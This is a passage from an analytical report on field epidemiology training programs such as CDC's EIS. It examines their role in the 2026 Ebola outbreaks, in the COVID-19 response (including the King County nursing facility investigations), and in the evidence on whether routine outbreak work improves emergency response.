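The people they supervise work under conditions that no training program can fix. Gédéon Banga Ngbape, a surveillance officer in Nizi, one of the worst-hit zones, told the Associated Press that he left home at 8 a.m. and returned around 11 p.m. or midnight. His teams received 60 to 70 alerts a day. A colleague who visited homes had to buy her own disinfectant. Staff at the local treatment center went on strike in August after more than three months without pay, and the center closed temporarily. The United States had pledged $375 million by 19 June, and the head of the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention said money for salaries was available.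 The Congolese government blamed the late pay on a switch from cash to mobile payments and on checks of payroll lists, to which someone had added unrelated names.

CDC's contribution inside DRC was mostly indirect. In June it had 24 permanent staff there and nearly 100 in Uganda, besides the 19 people on temporary deployment. Almost 400 others were working in the Emergency Operations Center or elsewhere in the United States. At the end of May, CDC had 54 people at airports and regulatory health stations. Pillai did not say at the June briefing how many of all these people were EIS officers.

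The same thing had happened in the 2018–2020 outbreak in eastern DRC. CDC sent five people to North Kivu in August 2018 and pulled them back after a few days, and security concerns kept American staff away from the front lines for the rest of the response. A visiting corps is of limited use if its government will not let it reach the patients. Local graduates can work in places where foreigners cannot, although rebels have threatened local responders as well. This access may be the best argument for funding FETPs rather than a larger EIS.

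### Uganda's reserve of medical staff

Uganda declared an outbreak of Bundibugyo virus on 15 May 2026, the same day as DRC. Most of its patients had traveled from DRC, and some then infected health workers. WHO Africa counts 20 confirmed cases and two deaths, while CDC gives 21 cases. By mid-July Uganda had reported no new case since 21 June, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus, Democratic Republic of the Congo* (2026). CDC said in May that 23 field epidemiologists it had trained were supporting the response.

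Patient care depended on a different kind of body, the national Emergency Medical Team, a reserve corps of health workers with ordinary hospital jobs. WHO Africa's *Ready when the call comes* describes how one member, Allan Mugarura, had just finished a night shift on a maternity ward when his phone rang late on 15 May. He traveled through the night by motorbike and car to Mulago hospital in Kampala, where he and other members prepared the treatment unit. It was ready for patients within 24 hours of the declaration. Before the team existed, the ministry had to find volunteers and equipment from scratch, and opening such a unit could take two to four weeks.

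Uganda began training members in December 2021 and tested them with simulations of outbreaks, patient transport and setting up treatment units. The roster had 148 people by 19 May 2026 and later grew to about 354, against a target of 480. The ministry takes only a few people from any one hospital, which reduces the disruption to ordinary care. After an agreement with DRC in June, Uganda sent 55 members across the border to two treatment centers, in Aru and Kasenyi.

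This reserve works because its members' ordinary jobs keep them in practice. A doctor on a maternity ward examines patients, controls infection and works nights all year, so the additional training can focus on what is different about Ebola. Few ordinary jobs give people daily practice in investigating outbreaks, so a reserve of field epidemiologists would be harder to run this way. Some of the Ebola work was still new to the clinicians. They had to take samples from suspected patients, which laboratory teams had previously done, and many used phones to translate because the patients spoke French.

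WHO Africa credits rapid deployment with saving lives and points out that only one of the 18 patients in the Mulago unit died (5.6 percent). In DRC, nearly half of the confirmed patients have died. The roster probably helped, but one more death would have doubled the unit's rate. Mulago also received its 18 patients over several weeks, while DRC had 725 in isolation on one day in July.

### Tanzania and Kenya

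Tanzania used its field epidemiologists before it had any known Ebola cases. AFENET's *TFELTP Engagement in Enhanced Ebola Virus Disease (EVD) Surveillance* (2026) describes how the country's program sent 88 residents and graduates (34 Advanced, 23 Intermediate and 31 Frontline) to eight high-risk regions for three weeks in June 2026. With ministry and international staff, they searched records dating from 1 April onwards at 198 health facilities, covering 564,691 consultations. They also reviewed 4,118 deaths for signs of Ebola or a similar disease, and asked communities about unusual deaths outside hospitals.

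The search produced 477 alerts, and the teams investigated them without finding a suspected or confirmed case. They also briefed 1,525 health workers and 105 traditional healers on how to recognize and report the disease. The work was close to the residents' normal job of auditing records and following up unusual reports, but faster and on a larger scale.

A search that finds no cases cannot show whether it would have found one if there had been one, so the result does not demonstrate the surveillance system's sensitivity, contrary to what AFENET writes. A better test would be to send fictitious reports through the system and count how many reach an investigator. Finding no cases is still reassuring, because the teams checked so many records in the regions where they thought Ebola was most likely to appear.

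In October 2026, a man who had traveled from DRC through Uganda to Nairobi died there in an isolation unit. Kenya had confirmed nine cases by 20 October, and CDC reports that the other eight were relatives or health workers who were already in quarantine when they were diagnosed, which is what contact tracing is meant to achieve. CDC does not say who did the tracing, so the success cannot be credited to FETP graduates in particular. ECDC's *Importation of Ebola cases to Kenya and Nigeria* (2026) shows that the virus had also reached Nigeria by 23 October, twelve years after the traveler from Liberia brought it there.

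### Why some outbreaks stayed small

Comparing these outbreaks gives a rough idea of how much depends on the corps. The last column shows confirmed cases for DRC, Uganda and Kenya in 2026 and all reported cases for the others.

| Outbreak | First known source | Vaccine available at the start | Conflict in the affected area | FETP in the country | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria, 2014 | Traveler | No | No | Yes | 20 |
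| Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone, 2014–2016 | Local spread | No | No | No | 28,610 |
| Eastern DRC, 2018–2020 | Local spread | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3,470 |
| Kasai, DRC, 2025 | Local spread | Yes | No | Yes | 64 |
| DRC, 2026 | Local spread | No | Yes | Yes | 12,550 by 2 December |
| Uganda, 2026 | Travelers | No | No | Yes | 20 |
| Kenya, 2026 | Traveler | No | No | Yes | 9 by 20 October |

All three outbreaks that began with travelers stayed at 20 cases or fewer, even without a vaccine. Each country had trained field epidemiologists, and Nigeria's almost complete follow-up of contacts is good evidence that they can help contain an outbreak of this size. It is harder to say how much they helped, because each country also had the advantage of finding its outbreak early.

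The corps's involvement cannot explain why DRC's last two outbreaks differed so much in size, because graduates of the same national program responded to both. The outbreaks began eight months apart, and the second, which is still going on, has had almost 200 times as many cases. The first, in Kasai, took place without comparable conflict and involved the Zaire type of the virus, for which a vaccine exists. The 2018–2020 outbreak suggests that the vaccine matters a great deal. It took place amid conflict in the same part of the country as the current outbreak, and responders vaccinated more than 236,000 people. It caused 3,470 cases in 22 months, while the current outbreak has caused more than three times as many in under seven months.

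Of the disadvantages in 2026, the corps may share responsibility only for late detection, because Frontline graduates are trained to notice unusual deaths. CDC says it has trained nearly 1,000 field epidemiologists in DRC over 20 years. That would exceed the international target of one per 200,000 people in a country of more than 100 million, if all of them were still working and had taken the longer courses. CDC does not say how many meet those conditions, or how many were working near Mongbwalu in April. Even an alert district officer there would have had to wait for the samples to reach Kinshasa. WHO Africa reports that testing devices now in Mongbwalu can give a result in under an hour.

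## Deployment against COVID-19

On 31 December 2019, China reported a cluster of unexplained pneumonia, later identified as COVID-19. Less than three months later, the world had more than 330,000 confirmed cases. In the Ebola outbreaks, CDC and health ministries could move people from unaffected places to affected ones, but during COVID-19 almost every district needed its own staff at the same time.

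On 21 January 2020, CDC activated its Emergency Operations Center and sent a team to Washington State, where a traveler from China had become the first confirmed American case. *CDC Deployments to State, Tribal, Local, and Territorial Health Departments for COVID-19* (Dirlikov, Fechter-Leggett et al., 2020) reports that 208 teams went to 55 health departments by 25 July, all at the departments' request. The teams drew on 726 people, who made 1,009 individual deployments. Fifty-three teams worked on nursing homes and other long-term care facilities, 24 on food processing plants, 12 on prisons and jails, and 10 on services for homeless people.

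Completed deployments lasted 20 days on average. If that was true of all 1,009, CDC had only about 110 people on these teams at any one time, or about two for each health department. Even so, these deployments produced 30 of the 90 COVID-19 reports that CDC's weekly bulletin had published by 28 August.

The figures do not separate EIS officers from other CDC staff, and they leave out officers who already had posts in health departments. But the pandemic clearly took up much of the corps's time. In October 2020, CDC canceled the following year's EIS conference because officers and their supervisors were still working on the response (CDC, *Attending EIS Conference*, 2020). Officers normally present their investigations at the conference, so they missed part of their training.

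The EIS graduates' network helped CDC start new studies. CDC's *COVID-19 Response is a Family Affair for EIS Alums* describes how Hannah Kirking, a graduate at CDC, set up a study of how the virus spread within households. She asked Eric Pevzner, the head of the EIS, to lead a team of current and former officers in Utah, where another graduate, the state epidemiologist Angela Dunn, got the state's approval. The team took swabs and blood samples from everyone in each household and returned later to see who else had become infected. Kirking recruited a second team for Wisconsin in the same way.

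### The nursing facility in King County

On 27 February 2020, a clinician in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, asked for a COVID-19 test for a 73-year-old woman with severe pneumonia. She lived in a skilled nursing facility with about 130 residents and 170 staff, and had not traveled or met anyone known to have the disease. CDC had just widened its testing criteria to include people with severe, unexplained pneumonia who had no such travel or contact. The result came back positive on 28 February, nine days after she fell ill, and she died three days later.

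By the day of the result, at least 45 residents and staff had symptoms. The county health department began investigating at once, and a CDC team joined on 1 March at the department's request. Seven EIS officers co-wrote the main paper on the outbreak (McMichael, Currie, Honein et al., 2020). The lead author, Temet McMichael, belonged to both the EIS and the county health department, so he was probably one of the officers with a local post.

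The investigators followed the usual steps of an outbreak investigation. They telephoned people with confirmed infections, or someone who could answer for them, to ask about symptoms, travel and close contacts, and took details of other illnesses from medical records. To find cases elsewhere, they emailed a survey to at least 100 long-term care facilities, with up to five reminders. They also checked ambulance transfers from these facilities every day and reviewed routine reports of flu-like illness. They telephoned each facility that had a cluster and visited those at highest risk to test people and train staff.

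By 18 March they had linked 167 cases to the first facility. The attack rates in the table use the approximate numbers of residents and staff.

| Group | Cases | Attack rate | Admitted to hospital | Died |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | 101 | about 78% | 55 | 34 |
| Staff | 50 | about 29% | 3 | 0 |
| Visitors | 16 | unknown | 8 | 1 |

The true attack rates may have been higher, because the investigators did not test everyone. They could not calculate a rate for visitors because they had no complete list of them.

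An earlier report, *COVID-19 in a Long-Term Care Facility* (McMichael, Clark and colleagues, 2020), found that at least eight other facilities had cases by 9 March. By 18 March, 30 facilities in the county had cases. Three of the first eight had a clear link to the original facility. Two shared a staff member with it, and the third had taken in two of its patients. The investigators could not tell which way the virus had traveled.

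From the survey and site visits, they concluded that the virus had probably been helped to spread by some staff working while ill or in more than one facility, a shortage of protective equipment, and some people not knowing how to use it. This is plausible, but the study did not compare these facilities with similar ones that had no cases, so it cannot show how much each factor mattered. The timing is also uncertain. Many patients had no recorded date of onset, so the epidemic curve uses the date of report, and the median delay from first symptoms to diagnosis was eight days.

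On 10 March Washington's governor ordered nursing homes and assisted living facilities to screen their staff and restrict visits. The screening relied heavily on symptoms. Three days later, investigators checked how well symptoms identified infected residents at a second King County facility, where a health worker had tested positive on 1 March. They tested 76 of the 82 residents, whether or not they seemed ill, and found the virus in 23 (Kimball, Hatfield and colleagues, 2020, *Asymptomatic and Presymptomatic SARS-CoV-2 Infections*).

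Symptoms were a poor guide to infection. Of the 23 residents who had symptoms, only ten had the virus. Of the 53 without symptoms, 13 had it, and ten of those 13 developed symptoms within a week. Isolating only the residents with symptoms would have missed more than half of those infected. Samples from people without symptoms also contained large amounts of viral genetic material, which suggests that they could infect others, although this study did not prove that they had.

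The facility had restricted visitors and begun checking residents twice a day as soon as it learned of its first case, but the virus kept spreading. NHS Specialist Pharmacy Service's *Presymptomatic SARS-CoV-2 Infections and Transmission in a Skilled Nursing Facility*, a summary of the follow-up study, reports that 57 of 89 residents had tested positive within 23 days of the first positive result.

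On 2 April, less than three weeks after the tests at the second facility, CDC and the federal agency that runs Medicare, the health insurance program for older Americans, issued guidance to test all residents of long-term care facilities, with Medicare paying for the tests. Dirlikov and colleagues say the guidance drew on the work in King County. The investigators had also published their main paper within four weeks of CDC's arrival, whereas the median paper from an Epi-Aid in 2005–2014 took more than two years. The number of lives the work saved is harder to estimate. Many facilities could not follow the guidance immediately because tests were scarce, and Kimball and colleagues had already suggested treating every resident as potentially infectious where testing was not possible.

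### What trainees and graduates did in other countries

In the spring of 2020, CDC and TEPHINET, the global network of training programs, asked 88 programs about their part in the response, and 65 (74 percent) replied. *Field epidemiology training programs contribute to COVID-19 preparedness and response globally* reports the share of these programs whose trainees or graduates had worked on each task:

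| Task | Share of responding programs |
|---|---|
| National coordination and planning | 98% |
| Surveillance, response teams and case investigation | 97% |
| Work at airports, ports and borders | 92% |
| Public information and community work | 82% |

Countries used graduates most often for national coordination and trainees most often for surveillance and case investigation. Fewer programs reported work in laboratories, infection control, patient care or logistics, which are further from the officers' training. In Namibia, people from the program pushed for a free hotline and staffed it around the clock for three weeks before others joined them. In Pakistan, the program's provincial units led case investigation and surveillance.

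The survey did not record how many people had done each task, so a program with one graduate in a call center counted the same as one with hundreds of people tracing contacts. *A scoping review on how field epidemiology training programs* (2024) gives 74 percent as the share of programs that reported taking part in the response, but this is the share that answered the survey, and all of those programs had taken part.

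*Continuing Contributions of Field Epidemiology Training Programs to Global COVID-19 Response* (Bell, Mittendorf and colleagues, 2022) reports on a second survey, conducted in 2021. Its response rate was much lower, with answers from 32 of 92 programs (35 percent). These programs had a total of 2,300 trainees and 7,372 graduates, not all of whom necessarily worked on COVID-19. Almost all the programs reported work on surveillance and coordination. More than a quarter had also taken on vaccination or helped to keep ordinary health services running. The program in Jordan, for example, trained health workers to give the vaccine.

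In both surveys, program directors and administrators reported on their own programs. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that these respondents had a motive to exaggerate, and the busiest programs may have had no time to reply. The surveys are good evidence that governments found many uses for field epidemiologists, but they did not measure how well the work was done or whether it reduced infections.

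Yemen shows that a training program can achieve little without the rest of a health system. An international evaluation gave the country one of its highest scores for having an FETP but found that it had little or no capacity to respond to outbreaks. Bell and colleagues conclude that "an FETP alone cannot yield an effective outbreak response". Yemen's trainees and graduates were still valuable during the pandemic because they could work in areas that war had made hard for foreign staff to reach.

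### Testing, contact tracing and political advice

In early February 2020, CDC sent American state laboratories a diagnostic test it had designed. Many laboratories found that one of the test's three components gave a positive signal even in samples without the virus. For most of the month, the majority of states had to send samples to Atlanta. At the end of February, federal officials let laboratories leave out the faulty component, and Washington's state laboratory used the other two when it tested the King County residents in March.

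EIS officers could not make up for the lack of tests, because in winter COVID-19 looked much like influenza and many infected people had no symptoms. Ebola can also resemble other diseases at first, but its patients usually become severely ill, so investigators can find a large share of them by searching hospital records and asking about deaths.

Late reporting, as well as the faulty test, contributed to the delay in King County. Health facilities there already had to report two or more cases of flu-like illness within 72 hours. The first facility's cluster began in mid-February, and rapid influenza tests on several residents were negative, but the health department did not hear about the increase in illness until 27 February. An earlier report might have brought investigators to the facility a week or more sooner, although they might have struggled to get anyone tested under the criteria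 of the time.

A corps of this size could not have done the country's contact tracing. In April 2020 the United States was confirming about 30,000 new cases a day. If each patient had ten contacts and tracers telephoned each contact daily during the 14-day quarantine, they would have to make 30,000 × 10 × 14, or 4.2 million, calls a day. That month the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Association of State and Territorial Health Officials estimated that the country needed about 100,000 additional contact tracers. Each would then have to make 42 calls a day, which is demanding but possible.

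The EIS had at most about 160 officers, judging by its intake in earlier years. If each officer had made 42 calls a day and done nothing else, the EIS could have kept up with 48 new cases a day nationwide.

| Group | People | Share of the 100,000 tracers needed |
|---|---|---|
| EIS officers in 2020 | at most 160 | 0.2% |
| CDC staff sent on COVID-19 deployments by January 2021 | 1,516 | 1.5% |
| Everyone who had trained in the EIS since 1951 | over 3,800 | about 4% |
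| All CDC staff who had supported the response by January 2021 | 8,382 | 8% |

The figures for CDC staff come from CDC's *COVID-19 By the Numbers*. The estimate of 100,000 may have been too low. Wuhan, a city of about 11 million people, had used about 9,000 tracers, and the same ratio would have required about 270,000 in the United States. By January 2021 the country was confirming roughly 250,000 cases a day, which would have required more than 800,000 tracers on the assumptions above. Automated text messages can replace many of the calls, and people have fewer contacts during a lockdown, but no realistic adjustment would make the work manageable for 160 officers.

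The King County results suggest that even a large tracing force would have had trouble. Unlike Ebola patients, people with COVID-19 may infect others before they feel ill, so tracers have to reach contacts within a day or two, which depends on fast testing.

Officers and graduates also could not make political leaders follow CDC's advice. In July 2020, more than 600 EIS graduates signed an open letter about the "ominous politicization and silencing" of CDC, according to KUNC's *Alumni Of Epidemic Intelligence Service Lament 'Silencing' of CDC* (2020). By October, 1,044 current and former officers had signed it, including two former CDC directors (Gizmodo, *More Than 1,000 CDC Officials Ask*). The letter called the absence of national leadership "unprecedented and dangerous" (Massie, 2020, *More than 1,000 current and former CDC staff hit out at Trump*).

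The large number of signatures shows that the network Langmuir built could organize itself, but the use of a public letter suggests that the network's members had failed to persuade the government privately. They were defending an agency many of them had worked for, so they were not neutral. *The CDC's management and COVID-19 vaccine recommendations during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports similar complaints from other people. Some health workers said that CDC's scientists were unbiased but that political appointees had begun to choose its messages. Other participants thought that staffing needs, rather than science, had shaped the rules for health workers.

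Political interference explains only part of CDC's difficulties. *Trumping the Centers for Disease Control* finds that direct interference seems to have eased after the change of administration in 2021, but critics still faulted the agency for changing its mask advice slowly and then without warning. Like the United States, the UK also acted late. Its public inquiry concluded in November 2025 that the country's four governments had done "too little, too late", even though senior scientific advisers met ministers regularly and appeared beside them at press conferences.

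### Was the corps let down, or was it the wrong thing to rely on?

A defender of the EIS could argue that the corps did its job and the institutions around it failed. The King County investigations, for example, contributed to national guidance about a month after CDC's team arrived. *50 States or 50 Countries*, written early in the pandemic, similarly calls the EIS a "shining star" in CDC's history and describes the wider response as fragmented and highly political.

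A comparison with Canada, which has its own program modeled on the EIS, gives this defense some support. About a year into the pandemic, Canada had reported 58 deaths per 100,000 people and the United States 152, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Confronting the Coronavirus*. Since both countries had such a corps, most of the difference must have other causes. But the comparison also implies that a good corps does little to determine how a country fares in a pandemic of this size.

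Critics can argue that a small, admired corps made the country look better prepared than it was, while governments neglected the much larger workforce that testing and tracing required. CDC described this neglect in its *FY 2022 Budget Request for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention*, telling Congress that the country had a "partial defense" that grows only in an emergency. It asked for a public health system that works well every day and can shift to new threats. CDC had a financial interest in saying this, but the shortage of tracers in 2020 supports its claim.

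It is much less certain that the EIS caused the neglect. Legislatures had many other reasons to spend little on local health departments and might have spent no more without the corps. The stronger criticism is that CDC had already seen the problem abroad and helped other countries set up Frontline courses for local staff, but kept the EIS as a single two-year program for a small group.

A larger EIS would not have solved the problem either. If each supervisor can manage 20 tracers, a force of 100,000 needs 5,000 supervisors, more than the EIS had trained in its history. Some of the supervisors would have to come from local health departments, and most of the tracers would need only short training. FETPs in several countries provided such training during the pandemic. When a new variant ended Vietnam's early success at containing the virus in 2021, graduates quickly set up online courses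 in infection control, laboratory quality and epidemiology. CDC reported in September 2025 that South Africa had recognized during the pandemic that it needed more field epidemiologists, had started its first Intermediate program, and was expanding it.

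## Does routine investigation improve emergency response?

Governments clearly find uses for field epidemiologists in an emergency. It is a stronger claim that investigating ordinary outbreaks makes them better at emergency response. Testing that claim would require comparing them with equally able people who don't investigate outbreaks, but most of the published evidence comes from asking graduates about their own training.

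### What graduates report

*Field Epidemiology Training Program global evaluation* (Moore, Rémy and colleagues, 2026) is the largest survey, with online responses from 1,493 graduates of Intermediate and Advanced programs in 49 countries between March and May 2022. Of these, 82 percent had worked on COVID-19, and 82 percent of that group said the skills they had learned were very or extremely helpful in the response. Of all respondents, 87 percent felt they could use the skills independently or as experts, and 71 percent found them very or extremely relevant to their current work.

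The researchers picked some participants deliberately and found others by snowball sampling, in which participants bring in people they know. Such a sample has no meaningful response rate, and people who valued the training were probably more likely to answer. Weighting the answers to match the makeup of the graduate population cannot correct for that. "Helpful" is also a weak standard, because graduates could truthfully call a skill helpful even if their ministry could have taught it to someone else in a week.

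*Field Epidemiology Training Programs (FETP) in the Eastern Mediterranean Region and Bangladesh* (Khader, Al Nsour and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2024 survey of 974 graduates (300 Frontline, 295 Intermediate and 379 Advanced). Program directors forwarded the survey link to their own contacts, so the response rate is again unknown. Between 75 and 85 percent of graduates had worked on COVID-19, depending on the level. Among Advanced graduates, 82 percent said they led outbreak investigations in their current job, and 47 percent rated themselves experts at it.

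The same graduates also wanted more training. At each level, about half chose emergency management from a list of 18 topics, placing it among the top three. More than 40 percent chose risk communication. Most of them had already worked through a pandemic, so their answers suggest that neither the course nor the experience had taught them enough about running a response.

Some of the answers are hard to believe. 111 respondents said they had completed CDC's fellowship in public health emergency management, which includes time in the agency's Emergency Operations Center in Atlanta. But *Adapting Longstanding Public Health Collaborations between Government of Kenya and CDC Kenya* reports that six Kenyans attended it between 2013 and November 2022. At Kenya's rate, 15 countries would have sent about 90 people, and many of them would not have answered this survey. Some respondents were probably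 thinking of a shorter course.

*Building public health capacity* (Flint, White and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey answered by 49 of 75 graduates (65 percent) of the Intermediate program in Papua New Guinea. They reported investigating 588 outbreaks since graduating, an average of 12 each over four to ten years. The true number of outbreaks may be lower, because colleagues who worked together could each have counted the same outbreak.

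Canadian graduates seem to get much less practice once they leave the program. In a survey reported in *Strengthening field epidemiology capacity in Canada*, the 24 graduates who answered (69 percent of those surveyed) had investigated 145 outbreaks as trainees and 48 since graduating. That averages about six each during the two-year program and two each afterwards, although the most recent graduates had had little time to investigate more. If this pattern is common, many of the graduates a government hopes to call up in an emergency will have the training but little recent practice.

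The literature is one-sided, as WHO staff acknowledge in *A scoping review on how field epidemiology training programs are addressing regional*. They found 30 papers, published between 2012 and 2021, on what trainees and graduates had done for their health ministries. All 30 described successes, and most came from people at institutions that fund or support the programs. Hardly any measured a health outcome, such as fewer outbreaks or faster control. The reviewers suspect that papers about badly run investigations are less likely to be published.

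### Comparing trained and untrained staff

*Evaluating the impact of field epidemiology training programs* (Flint, Housen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 16 formal evaluations of these programs (FETPs). Fourteen were purely descriptive, and only two compared people or places with and without training. Only four looked at long-term effects. The review found "little direct evidence of the impacts attributable to FETPs".

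*A comparative cross-sectional evaluation of the Field Epidemiology Training Program-Frontline in Ethiopia* (Kebebew, Takele and colleagues, 2022) compared 74 district surveillance officers who had taken the Frontline course with 76 from neighboring districts who had not. The researchers interviewed the officers and inspected their forms and reports.

| Measure | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
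| Completeness of weekly reports | 92% | 84% |
| Weekly reports on time | 87% | 80% |
| Had searched actively for cases in the past six months | 88% | 72% |
| Had trained other staff in the past six months | 88% | 65% |
| Had investigated cases of urgently notifiable diseases | 93% | 91% |

Investigating cases is the closest of these to emergency work, and trained and untrained officers were about equally likely to do it. The quality of their outbreak reports did not differ by a statistically significant amount either. The course may still have improved investigations. Since 91 percent of untrained officers already investigated cases, that share had little room to rise, and it doesn't measure how well they investigated.

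The reporting results are weaker than they look. The p-value of 0.035 for on-time reports comes from a one-sided test, which assumes in advance that training could only help. A two-sided test gives about 0.07, above the usual 0.05 threshold. The researchers selected officers at random from each group, but the training had not been randomly assigned, and the trained officers had other advantages. They had a year more experience on average, more of them had a bachelor's degree, and 85 percent had taken a separate four-day course in emergency management, compared with 49 percent of the untrained officers.

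In the other comparison, a mapping study of Kenya, Macharia and colleagues examined whether reporting between 2014 and 2017 was better where there were more graduates. Flint and colleagues count it among the studies that found better reporting, but note that wider surveillance reforms and other courses may have influenced the results in Ethiopia and Kenya.

Roka, Oyugi and colleagues (2021), in *Impact Evaluation of the Kenya Frontline Field Epidemiology Training Program*, ran a before-and-after study, also in Kenya, with no comparison group. They set out to survey all 215 graduates of the course. Al Nsour, Khasawneh and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of field epidemiology training programs*, report that 103 took part and that many of them skipped the repeat surveys. The average score for data quality rose from 75.6 percent at the start to 84.5 percent 18 months after graduation. Agreement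 between local, county and national figures also improved, but that improvement could have been due to chance.

These studies provide fairly good evidence that short courses improve routine reporting, but little evidence about emergencies. They also test the effect of a course, while the readiness claim is about the effect of continuing to investigate outbreaks afterward.

### The 7-1-7 target

A more direct way to judge a response is to time it. In 2021 the former CDC director Thomas Frieden and colleagues proposed the 7-1-7 target, which sets three limits:

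- **Seven days to detect.** Someone records the event within 7 days of its emergence. For a disease that is not normally present, the clock starts when the first patient develops symptoms. For a common disease, it starts when cases rise above a set level.
- **One day to notify.** The responsible public health authority hears of the event within 1 day of its detection.
- **Seven days to respond.** Responders complete seven early actions within 7 days of notification. They start an investigation, assess the risk, confirm the cause in a laboratory, begin treatment and infection control in health facilities, take control measures in the community, inform the public, and set up a way to coordinate the work.

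*Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response* (Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues, 2023) applied the 7-1-7 target to 41 serious events in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda. *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response* (Watakulsin, Jitpeera and colleagues, 2026) applied it to 1,435 events in Thailand.

| Share of events meeting the target | Five countries, 2018–2022 | Thailand, January 2024–June 2025 |
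|---|---|---|
| Detection | 54% | 85% |
| Notification | 71% | 73% |
| Early response | 49% | 83% |
| All three | 27% | 50% |

Thailand's FETP is one of the oldest, but the table does not show that it works better than the others. Two thirds of the Thai events were single cases, whereas officials in the five countries chose serious events to review. The Thai percentages also leave out events with missing dates, and only 827 of the 1,435 events had all the dates needed. If none of the rest had met all three limits, the overall share meeting them would be 29 percent.

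In the five countries, responders began at least one of the seven actions within a day in 80 percent of events but finished all seven on time in only 49 percent, so the delay usually came after they had started. The most common obstacles to response were a lack of ready money (9 of 56), slow laboratory confirmation (7) and shortages of drugs, vaccines or protective equipment (7). Only three of the 56 were shortages of public health staff. Nigeria cut its median response time from six days to two after it set up a fund that could pay for investigations quickly.

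The most common obstacle to detection was that health workers did not suspect the disease (12 of 41). The people who need to notice an outbreak first are mostly clinicians outside any field-epidemiology corps.

The researchers matched 291 obstacles and helpful factors to a standard list of national capacities. Only two matched the item for having an FETP or similar program, but at least four of the five countries already had one, so officials had little reason to name its absence as an obstacle. The Thai results support the case for training more, because the most common single obstacle to response there was that health professionals had too little training in surveillance and response (46 of 297).

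Responders were often fastest with the diseases they saw least. In the five countries, they took a median of 3 days to complete early response actions for viral hemorrhagic fevers such as Lassa fever, 17 days for outbreaks from food or water, and 31 days for vaccine-preventable diseases such as measles. In Thailand, they responded within the time limit in 99 percent of events involving dangerous or emerging diseases and 73 percent of those involving food or water. If speed depended mainly on practice, one would expect the opposite. The priority given to dangerous diseases explains the difference better, since Thai law requires officials to investigate the most dangerous ones within 12 hours. Routine work may still have taught responders the skills they used in urgent cases.

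The target covers only the early stage of an event, so meeting it doesn't show whether a health system could sustain a response for months. Officials judged their own performance and reconstructed many of the dates afterwards. Bochner and several co-authors work for Resolve to Save Lives, the organization that promotes the target. They acknowledge that researchers still need to test whether faster responses reduce illness and death.

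### Why it is hard to isolate the effect of practice

Programs choose people who are likely to do well. The EIS turns away most of its applicants, and many of those it accepts would probably have been useful in an emergency without going on an Epi-Aid. Selection continues after graduation, because ministries tend to give their most capable graduates the leading roles in a crisis.

Governments also rarely start a training program without making other changes at the same time. After the West African Ebola epidemic, countries that opened Frontline courses were often also building laboratories, emergency centers and electronic reporting systems. When a district's performance then improves, managers may credit the part they know best. *Building epidemiological capacity to strengthen health systems*, an evaluation of Papua New Guinea's Advanced program, quotes a senior manager who said the improvement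 in districts since 2023 "reflects the FETP training". The manager may be right, but could not know how those districts would have done without it.

Flint and colleagues recommend contribution analysis for this problem and used it in Papua New Guinea. Evaluators write down the steps by which training should lead to better health, then look for evidence of each step and for other explanations. The method is affordable and can show where a program breaks down, such as when managers ignore graduates' advice. But evaluators cannot use it to estimate how much worse the response would have been without the program.

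Severe emergencies are also too rare for a simple comparison, and the Ebola outbreaks show that they differ too much from one another. In the survey by Khader and colleagues, only 44 of the 830 graduates who answered the question had worked on Ebola. COVID-19 gave almost everyone emergency experience, but it struck countries with and without strong programs at the same time and overwhelmed both.

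### Which skills carry over

The data are inconclusive, so the table compares what officers do in routine investigations and in emergencies. The judgments in the last column are based on that comparison, because nobody has measured how much practice at each task helps in an emergency.

| Task | In an ordinary outbreak | In a large emergency | Does practice carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a case definition | The team writes and revises its own | National officials set one, and it may decide who gets a test | Mostly |
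| Keeping a line list | Tens or hundreds of rows | Thousands of rows from many places, matched to laboratory results | Partly |
| Finding the source | Often the main aim | Vital at first, less so once the route of spread is known | Yes, but for a short time |
| Tracing contacts | Only for diseases that spread between people | Often the largest job | Yes for interviews, little for managing hundreds of tracers |
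| Briefing officials and the public | Usually one health department | Ministers, national media and frightened communities | Partly |
| Moving staff, vaccines and supplies | A small part of the work | A large part of the work | Hardly |
| Advising political leaders in a crisis | Rare | Constant | Hardly |

Officers write case definitions the same way at any scale, but the constraints differ. They normally start with a loose definition, but in early 2020 the United States had too few COVID-19 tests to do that. An experienced officer would have recognized the danger of narrow testing criteria but could not have produced more tests.

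Line lists change more as outbreaks grow. One person can correct a list of 75 church guests by hand. With thousands of patients, several offices enter the same person under different spellings, and laboratory results arrive separately from case reports. An officer who has kept small lists knows which facts to collect, but managing a large list also takes database skills. That may be one reason so many graduates ask for training in statistics and data software.

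How well routine work prepares officers for contact tracing depends on which outbreaks they have investigated. Officers investigating measles or tuberculosis have to follow patients' contacts for weeks, which isn't necessary when contaminated lettuce makes people ill in several states. Measles and tuberculosis investigations are therefore much better practice for Ebola, as polio work was in Nigeria. A corps that mainly investigates food poisoning is better prepared for another contaminated vaccine, like Cutter's polio vaccine in 1955, than for another Ebola epidemic.

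Officers get the least practice in logistics. Only 3 of the 36 Ugandan mpox projects that Migisha and colleagues reviewed concerned the capacity of the health system and its workforce. The projects included assessments of protective equipment, isolation space and laboratory delays. Fellows could therefore help the people running the supply system by measuring its shortages, but that is different from running it.

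CDC and some governments already treat emergency management as a separate skill. CDC's emergency management fellowship is separate from its epidemiology programs, and one graduate went on to manage Kenya's emergency center. Thailand has a field epidemiology management course alongside its FETP. FETP graduates can also learn management later in their careers, since 83 percent of those in the survey by Moore and colleagues supervise other people. But they learn it by being in charge, and many junior officers investigate outbreaks without being in charge.

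### Do relationships matter more than technique?

A defender of the standing corps can accept most of this and reply that small outbreaks matter mainly because they build trust among laboratory directors, district officers and national epidemiologists, not because they teach technique. An officer can learn an interview script in a day, but trust takes much longer and is hard to start building in the middle of an epidemic.

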